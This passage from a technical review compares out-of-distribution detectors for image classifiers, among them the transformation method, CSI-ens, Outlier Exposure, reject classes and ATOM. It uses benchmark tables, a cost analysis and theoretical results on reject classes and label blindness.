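The transformation method's lead over CSI-ens comes from Places365 and CIFAR-10. Without those two datasets, the transformation method averages about 80.5 and CSI-ens about 80.8. Its results on both datasets also depend on $L_{\text{sup}}$, which adds 14.75 points on Places365 and 12.31 on CIFAR-10 but lowers the textures result by 7.48 points.

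It is unclear why predicting the class of transformed images helps so much with one collection of scenes and not at all with the other. The way the images were prepared could be involved. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artefacts in widely used versions of LSUN and ImageNet, which made the images easy to detect. Without class labels, CSI scored 97.5 on the faulty LSUN images and 90.3 on a corrected set. A similar fault in Places365 could explain that result, but resizing would not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because CIFAR-10 images are already the same size as CIFAR-100's.

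The CIFAR-10 result would matter most if it held up, because the reject classes had barely improved on Outlier Exposure (OE) for these near outliers. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so the 13-point lead over CSI-ens on this one test needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it.

The smaller leads also depend heavily on single test collections. On CIFAR-10, leaving out Places365 cuts the advantage over CSI-ens from 1.30 points to about 0.4. On ImageNet-30, most of the advantage comes from photographs of food, where the method scores 96.49 and CSI-ens 89.04. Over the other six collections, the method averages 96.9 and CSI-ens 96.5, and CSI-ens is better on dogs, pets and textures.

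Mohseni's team seems to have tested CSI-ens fairly. On ImageNet-30, for example, they got 94.15 for birds and 89.04 for food, close to the 94.6 and 88.9 that Tack and colleagues had reported. SSD's scores may be too low. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Mohseni's table gives AUROCs of 93.80 for house numbers and 94.05 for textures, while Sehwag and colleagues list 99.6 and 97.6 in their published code. The network or the training may have differed. Even with the higher figures, SSD's average would be about 94.0, still below both CSI-ens and the transformation method.

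The main comparison covers only multi-class classification, where every training image has a class label. CSI also works without labels, and Tack and colleagues had reported average AUROCs for it of 89.6 on CIFAR-100 and 91.6 on ImageNet-30 on problems with a single normal class.

Labels do not help with every kind of outlier. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, adding $L_{\text{sup}}$ raised the score on CIFAR-100 outliers from 93.24 to 94.07 but lowered it on house numbers from 99.92 to 96.60. CSI's results look similar. Its score on CIFAR-100 rose from 89.2 without labels to 92.2 for the labelled ensemble, while its score on house numbers fell from 99.8 to 97.9. Class labels may direct a network towards the details that separate similar objects and make it worse at detecting plainly different ones. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, however, $L_{\text{sup}}$ improved the detection of house numbers.

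### The price of the ensemble

The full score is slow to compute for a detector that has to run on every frame. The heads are small, but each transformed copy of the image has to pass through the encoder. With the original image and one copy for each of the seven transformations, the system needs eight passes per frame. If one pass took 10 milliseconds, eight would take about 80, reducing the rate from 100 frames a second to about 12. Using fewer transformations would take less time.

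Using the main head alone avoids this extra computation. Training still uses all the transformations, but at run time the system processes only the original image and computes the entropy of one prediction. But the results in the tables above are for the full ensemble, so they do not apply to the main head alone.

CSI-ens also takes longer than a single prediction. Tack and colleagues describe it as four times slower because it uses four rotations. That is half the time an ensemble with eight passes would take.

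At BMVC, Mohseni and colleagues said that their method adds no computation or memory compared with ensembles of networks or with repeated runs that switch off parts of the network at random. Both alternatives need a lot of computation, so the 2020 method, which needs only a single pass, is a much stricter standard for comparison.

### Four criteria for a practical detector

Average AUROC says little about whether a detector is usable, so Mohseni and colleagues proposed four criteria:

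1. Training should need no outliers, which they call "zero-shot" training.
2. The detector should not depend on settings tuned to the outliers it will face.
3. It should work on many kinds of outlier, near and far, and on mixtures of them.
4. It should keep working when images are blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted.

They compared eight detectors by these criteria, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. One that has not come up so far is the Gram matrix detector, which checks whether the correlations between a network's features fall outside the range found in training. House numbers served as the far outliers and CIFAR-100 as the near ones:

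| Detector | Dependence on tuned settings | Trains without outliers | Average AUROC | Far | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | high | no | 91.15 | 96.70 | 85.80 |
| Mahalanobis | high | no | 95.35 | 99.10 | 88.51 |
| OE | low | no | 96.24 | 98.76 | 93.41 |
| Rotation and translation prediction | low | yes | 94.05 | 97.96 | 91.91 |
| CSI-ens | low | yes | 94.37 | 97.38 | 90.60 |
| Gram matrices | none | yes | 94.17 | 99.50 | 79.01 |
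| SSD | none | yes | 92.47 | 93.80 | 90.40 |
| Transformation method | none | yes | 95.67 | 96.60 | 94.07 |

OE has the highest average, 0.57 points above the transformation method, so anyone with a suitable collection of auxiliary outliers would still have reason to use it. Among the methods that don't need such a collection, the transformation method has the best average and the best result on near outliers. On far outliers it beats only SSD. The Gram matrix detector shows the opposite pattern, with the best result on house numbers and the worst on CIFAR-100, which is why the third criterion requires both kinds of test. The comparison omits Mohseni's own reject-class method.

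The ratings for tuned settings are open to dispute. The transformation method has many settings, including the choice of transformations and a weight for each, and is rated "none" because it sets them using ordinary data. CSI is rated "low", although it also chooses its transformation without outliers, and Tack and colleagues kept the weight between its two losses at 1 in every experiment. The near-outlier score for CSI-ens is lower here than the 92.06 in the main results, and using 92.06 would reduce the transformation method's lead on near outliers from 3.5 points to 2.

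The fourth criterion matters on a road, where bad weather or a dirty lens often spoils the picture. Training with $L_{\text{sup}}$ might help, since the network learns to classify blurred and noisy copies, but this needs a direct test. In the BMVC abstract, Mohseni and colleagues claim better robustness than earlier methods. Their conference poster describes a test with 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths but gives no results from it.

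## What later tests and theory showed, 2020 to 2026

### An independent test of the reject classes

In their ATOM study, Chen and colleagues retrained Mohseni's 2020 detector under the name SOFL and compared it with Outlier Exposure (OE). They kept the original loss weight and the original numbers of reject classes and outliers. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of ordinary images, then counted the outliers that it also accepted. Mohseni's FPR95 counts false alarms instead, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. These are the shares of outliers accepted, in per cent, averaged over six outlier collections:

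| Training data | Network | Auxiliary outliers | Reject classes | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | Tiny Images | 2.78 | 3.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | Tiny Images | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | ImageNet crops | 6.96 | 9.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | Tiny Images | 43.36 | 49.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | Tiny Images | 66.57 | 46.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | ImageNet crops | 20.95 | 18.52 |

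The reject classes beat OE in all three CIFAR-10 comparisons but in only one of the three on CIFAR-100. The largest gap, about 20 points, is in OE's favour and appears when only the network design changes. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

The reject-class networks also trained for longer. They trained for 200 passes through the CIFAR images, and the second hundred included about 25 million outlier images. The OE networks trained for 100 passes with about 10 million outlier images. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reject classes from that of extra training, a problem the 2020 experiments also had.

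The six collections used to test the CIFAR classifiers were house numbers, textures and four sets of scenes, all of them far outliers. Chen and colleagues didn't use either CIFAR dataset as outliers for the other, the case in which the reject classes had barely improved on OE.

They did test distorted outliers, making 75 versions of each with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five strengths, and keeping the version the detector rated most like an ordinary image. With DenseNet and Tiny Images, the CIFAR-10 detector with reject classes accepted 62.07% of these, and OE accepted 56.25%. On CIFAR-100 both accepted more than 99.9%. The ranking again depended on the set-up. With ImageNet crops as auxiliary outliers, the CIFAR-10 figures were 22.30% for the reject classes and 49.84% for OE.

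Judging a detector by the worst of 75 distortions is harsh, and these figures are a poor guide to its performance in typical fog. The test also left the ordinary images undistorted, so it doesn't show how often a detector would reject a familiar object because of fog or a dirty lens.

Neither method withstood adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to mislead the detector. On CIFAR-10, the reject-class method accepted 99.98% of the altered outliers and OE accepted 99.94%. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mailbox that a vehicle misclassifies as a speed-limit sign, but their experiments, like Mohseni's, use no road images.

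Their own detector, ATOM, has a single reject class. It trains on adversarially altered outliers and chooses its auxiliary images more carefully. Before each training pass, it ranks 400,000 random auxiliary images by how hard they are to recognise as outliers, skips a fixed share of the hardest, and trains on the next 100,000. On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted 20.55% of adversarially altered outliers and 25.26% of distorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 93.15% of the distorted ones.

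Skipping the hardest images matters because some of those in Tiny Images belong to CIFAR classes. When ATOM trained on the hardest images for CIFAR-100, it accepted 44.38% of unaltered outliers. Skipping the hardest eighth reduced this to 26.91%. With ImageNet crops, which contain far fewer images from CIFAR classes, training on the hardest worked best. Mohseni's method drew its auxiliary images at random and had no safeguard against including images from CIFAR classes.

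Choosing the outlier images helped even without adversarial training. A version with one reject class and selected outliers accepted 1.87% of unaltered outliers on CIFAR-10 and 36.94% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.78% and 43.36% for Mohseni's method, which has several reject classes. The one-class version also used fewer outlier images. These results show that several reject classes aren't necessary to reach rates this low, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the choice of outliers also differed.

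### The score that a reject class learns

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues asked what these methods would learn with unlimited data and perfect training. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ comes from the ordinary training data rather than the auxiliary outliers, and let $c_k(x)$ be the probability that it belongs to class $k$ if it is an ordinary image.

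Cross-entropy loss is smallest when the network's output equals the average of the labels that go with an image. With one reject class, an image like $x$ has the label $k$ in a share $\pi(x)c_k(x)$ of cases and the reject label in the rest. The best possible network therefore outputs

$$p_k(x) = \pi(x)\,c_k(x) \quad (k \le K), \qquad p_{K+1}(x) = 1-\pi(x).$$

OE has no reject label. In the remaining cases, its target is the uniform distribution over the known classes, so the ideal output is

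$$p_k(x) = \pi(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1-\pi(x)}{K}.$$

Changing the loss weight $\lambda$ has the same effect as making outliers more or less common. It changes $\pi(x)$ but not the form of the result.

These outputs lead to three scores, all higher for images that look ordinary. With a reject class, a detector can use one minus the reject probability, which equals $\pi(x)$, or the highest probability of a known class, which is $\pi(x)\max_k c_k(x)$. OE's usual score is its own highest class probability,

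$$\pi(x)\Big[\max_k c_k(x) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big] + \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

If the test outliers come from the same source as the auxiliary ones, $\pi(x)$ is the best possible score. The other two scores also use the classifier's confidence in the class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which this makes OE fail. A network sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same everywhere, so the best answer for a photograph of that side is an equal probability for every country, or 10% each if there are ten countries. OE also trains the network to answer 10% each for its auxiliary outliers, in this case poker chips, so it can't distinguish the chips from half of the coin photographs. A network with a reject class can separate them easily.

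Bitterwolf and colleagues analysed only a single reject class, but their argument extends to Mohseni's several. Suppose that the pseudo-label rule puts outliers like $x$ into reject class $j$ in a share $q_j(x)$ of cases. The ideal output for that class is $(1-\pi(x))\,q_j(x)$. Since every outlier goes into some reject class, the shares add up to one, and so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{R} p_{K+j}(x) = \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\sum_{j=1}^{R} q_j(x) = 1-\pi(x).$$

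This sum equals the output of a single reject class, however the rule divides up the outliers. Mohseni's detection score is this sum, so several classes can't improve the ideal score. Any benefit has to come from training, for instance if the extra outputs help the network learn better features.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same network design, schedule and number of outliers. Averaged over five combinations of training data and auxiliary outliers, the reject-class network accepted 19.29% of outliers at 95% coverage when scored by reject probability, 19.58% when scored by the highest known class, and 19.62% when scored with OE's formula. OE itself accepted 19.53%, and a plain classifier accepted 60.83%. Nearly all the benefit thus came from training with auxiliary outliers rather than from the choice between OE and a reject class.

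The averages hide large differences between near and far outliers, however. These are the shares accepted, in per cent, with photographs from the OpenImages collection as auxiliary outliers:

| Classifier and test outliers | Reject class, reject probability | Reject class, highest known class | OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 2.36 | 7.51 | 9.58 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | 72.00 | 55.16 | 54.05 |
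| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 11.58 | 37.06 | 47.36 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | 93.94 | 84.50 | 84.64 |

The reject probability is much better than the highest class probability at detecting house numbers, but much worse at detecting near outliers. It depends entirely on the boundary between the training data and the auxiliary images, and a near outlier can easily fall on the training data's side. The highest class probability can still detect that outlier, because the classifier may split its probability among several known classes.

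Mohseni's 2020 results for CIFAR-100 show a similar pattern, with a large gain over OE on house numbers and almost none on near outliers. The choice of score probably explains part of this, regardless of the number of reject classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend using the highest known-class probability as the score when the kind of outlier is unknown, as it would be on a road. Mohseni's network already computes these probabilities, so it could use that score without retraining.

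### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out offensive images in it. The OpenImages training set has almost nine million photographs, which Bitterwolf's team shrank to the size of CIFAR images. They also reported results with Tiny Images to allow comparison with earlier work.

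The best CIFAR results for Mohseni's 2020 method depended on Tiny Images, which has since been withdrawn. Repeating the experiments with an available collection would therefore probably give different numbers.

Copies of the old Tiny Images collection remain in use. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included 300,000 of its images in one experiment in *AOE*. Their main CIFAR experiments follow OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that fixes the datasets and the evaluation procedure. These experiments use Tiny ImageNet-597, a set of downsized images from 597 ImageNet classes, as the auxiliary outliers. Despite its name, this set is unrelated to Tiny Images.

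### Where the methods stand on a common benchmark

The benchmark results include OCL, a later method that puts outliers into one extra class. Its designers developed it for training sets in which some classes are rare, so it isn't a copy of Mohseni's detector, but it is the closest relative in the comparison. AOE, Wan and colleagues' own method, modifies OE. It replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, so that a school bus can remain closer to "truck" than to "cat". The best method on near outliers that trains without any outliers is PSKD, in which the network learns partly from its own predictions. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the AUROCs in per cent are:

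| Detector | Uses auxiliary outliers | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | no | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| PSKD | no | 81.45 | 82.40 |
| OE | yes | 88.30 | 81.41 |
| OCL | yes | 88.91 | 83.67 |
| AOE | yes | 88.32 | 86.04 |

OCL and OE are close on near outliers, as Bitterwolf's analysis would suggest. They are even closer on CIFAR-10, where OCL scores 94.84 and OE scores 94.82. OCL slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Its CIFAR-100 classifier gets 75.96% of them right, compared with 76.84% for OE and 77.25% for a plain classifier.

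The average gain of about seven points that auxiliary outliers seem to bring on near outliers is misleading. It combines results on two test sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a separate collection of reduced ImageNet pictures. OE scores 99.89 on Tiny ImageNet, but its auxiliary outliers are also reduced ImageNet pictures, so the network has already seen thousands of pictures of the same kind, though of different classes. On CIFAR-10, OE scores only 76.70, and AOE scores about the same, 76.76. VOS, which generates artificial outliers instead of using real ones, scores 79.14 on CIFAR-10 and 82.73 on Tiny ImageNet. OE's advantage over VOS on near outliers therefore comes entirely from the test set that resembles its training outliers.

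The transformation method's reported AUROC of 91.56 for the same pairing, with CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, looks even more surprising beside these figures. It is more than 12 points above the best result that Wan and colleagues list separately for that pairing. Differences in training procedures could explain a few points. But in Mohseni's own tests, OE, the reject classes and CSI-ens all scored between 77 and 79, within the 2026 range. Other detectors therefore scored in the seventies on this task in three different experimental set-ups, and only the transformation method scored above 90. Wan and colleagues didn't test it, so their results don't show whether the figure reflects a real advance or the original set-up.

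The 2026 results also depended heavily on experimental details. Wan and colleagues repeated their training runs with different random starting points. On CIFAR-100, OE accepted an average of 54.82% of far outliers, with a standard deviation of 2.79 points, so gaps of a few points between the single runs in the ATOM study are weak evidence. Replacing the standard ResNet-18 with a WideResNet raised OE's AUROC on far outliers from 81.41 to 88.92, a gain more than three times the difference between OE and OCL.

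### What a network can miss without labels

Near outliers in these benchmarks still come from a different dataset than the training images, so a detector may recognise them by differences between the datasets rather than by class. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) removed this cue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* and proved that detectors trained without class labels can fail completely, a problem they call label blindness.

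Suppose that an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network trains on a task $y_1$, such as predicting a rotation, whose answer depends only on $x_1$. The class that matters to the user depends only on $x_2$. The theorem assumes that training finds features $z$ that minimise

$$L = I(x_1,x_2;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises features that store a lot about the image. The second rewards features that help with the training task.

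The proof compares all features that contain everything needed for the task. These features all receive the same reward, so the best ones store the least information. Information about $x_2$ adds to what is stored without increasing the reward, so the optimal features have $I(x_2;z)=0$, and no detection score computed from them can reveal an unknown class. Yang and colleagues also show that choosing different known classes doesn't help, as long as that choice depends only on $x_2$.

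In their example, a network can learn to recognise faces without learning what distinguishes anger from surprise. When they mapped which parts of the picture influenced such a network, the eyebrows and mouth had little effect. Warning signs could pose the same problem for a network that predicts rotations. It can predict a sign's rotation from the triangular outline without learning the symbol inside, and a sign with an unknown symbol has the same outline.

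Real networks don't compress perfectly, and the two parts of an image are seldom fully independent. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the argument with Fano's inequality, a standard result that sets a minimum error rate when features carry little information about the label. They then tested what happens in practice. They split the classes of a single dataset at random, trained on three quarters of them and used the rest as outliers, which they call adjacent outliers. They repeated this with three different splits. The AUROCs, in per cent, are:

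| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| Contrastive learning, no labels | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 71.4 | 48.1 |

On adjacent outliers, rotation prediction does no better than chance on four of the five datasets, and contrastive learning does nearly as badly on faces and cars. The same kind of detector scored between 98.1 and 99.8 when it was trained on faces, cars or food and the outliers were CIFAR images. A detector can therefore score well on far outliers and still fail almost completely on adjacent ones.

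The theorem is relevant to the transformation method only if someone trains it without class labels, because the network could then learn to recognise blur, noise or rotation and ignore the object. Mohseni's published comparison used labels throughout. The main head had to separate the known classes, so the shared features had to contain information about them. The rotation test also does not exactly match the unlabelled version, because Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image's features to those of its nearest training images, whereas the transformation method uses the entropy of its heads.

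Labels don't guarantee success either, because a classifier needs to learn only the details that separate its known classes, and a new class may differ in some other way. Even with labels, the plain classifier scored only 69.2 on car models.

Pretraining on captioned images can help if the captions cover the distinctions the detector has to make. With its best scoring rule, CLIPN, a detector built on a model trained to match pictures with text, reached 84.9 on food and 81.1 on cars, but its best result on facial expressions was 58.7. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions, because many car captions name the make and model, whereas a picture captioned "angry" may show a fist rather than a face.

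Yang and colleagues argue that almost no real system can rule out adjacent outliers, because a finite sample can always miss a class and no dataset contains anything from after its collection date. They give the example of a medical dataset, which can't include future diseases. Road sign datasets have the same limitation, since authorities may introduce new signs while a vehicle is in service. A direct test would withhold some sign classes from a road dataset and train on the rest, as Yang and colleagues did with cars. It would also need to follow objects over many frames, because a vehicle usually sees a sign more than once before it must act. Yang, Chen, Bitterwolf, Wan and their colleagues all scored still images one at a time, and none of them tested detectors on road scenes.
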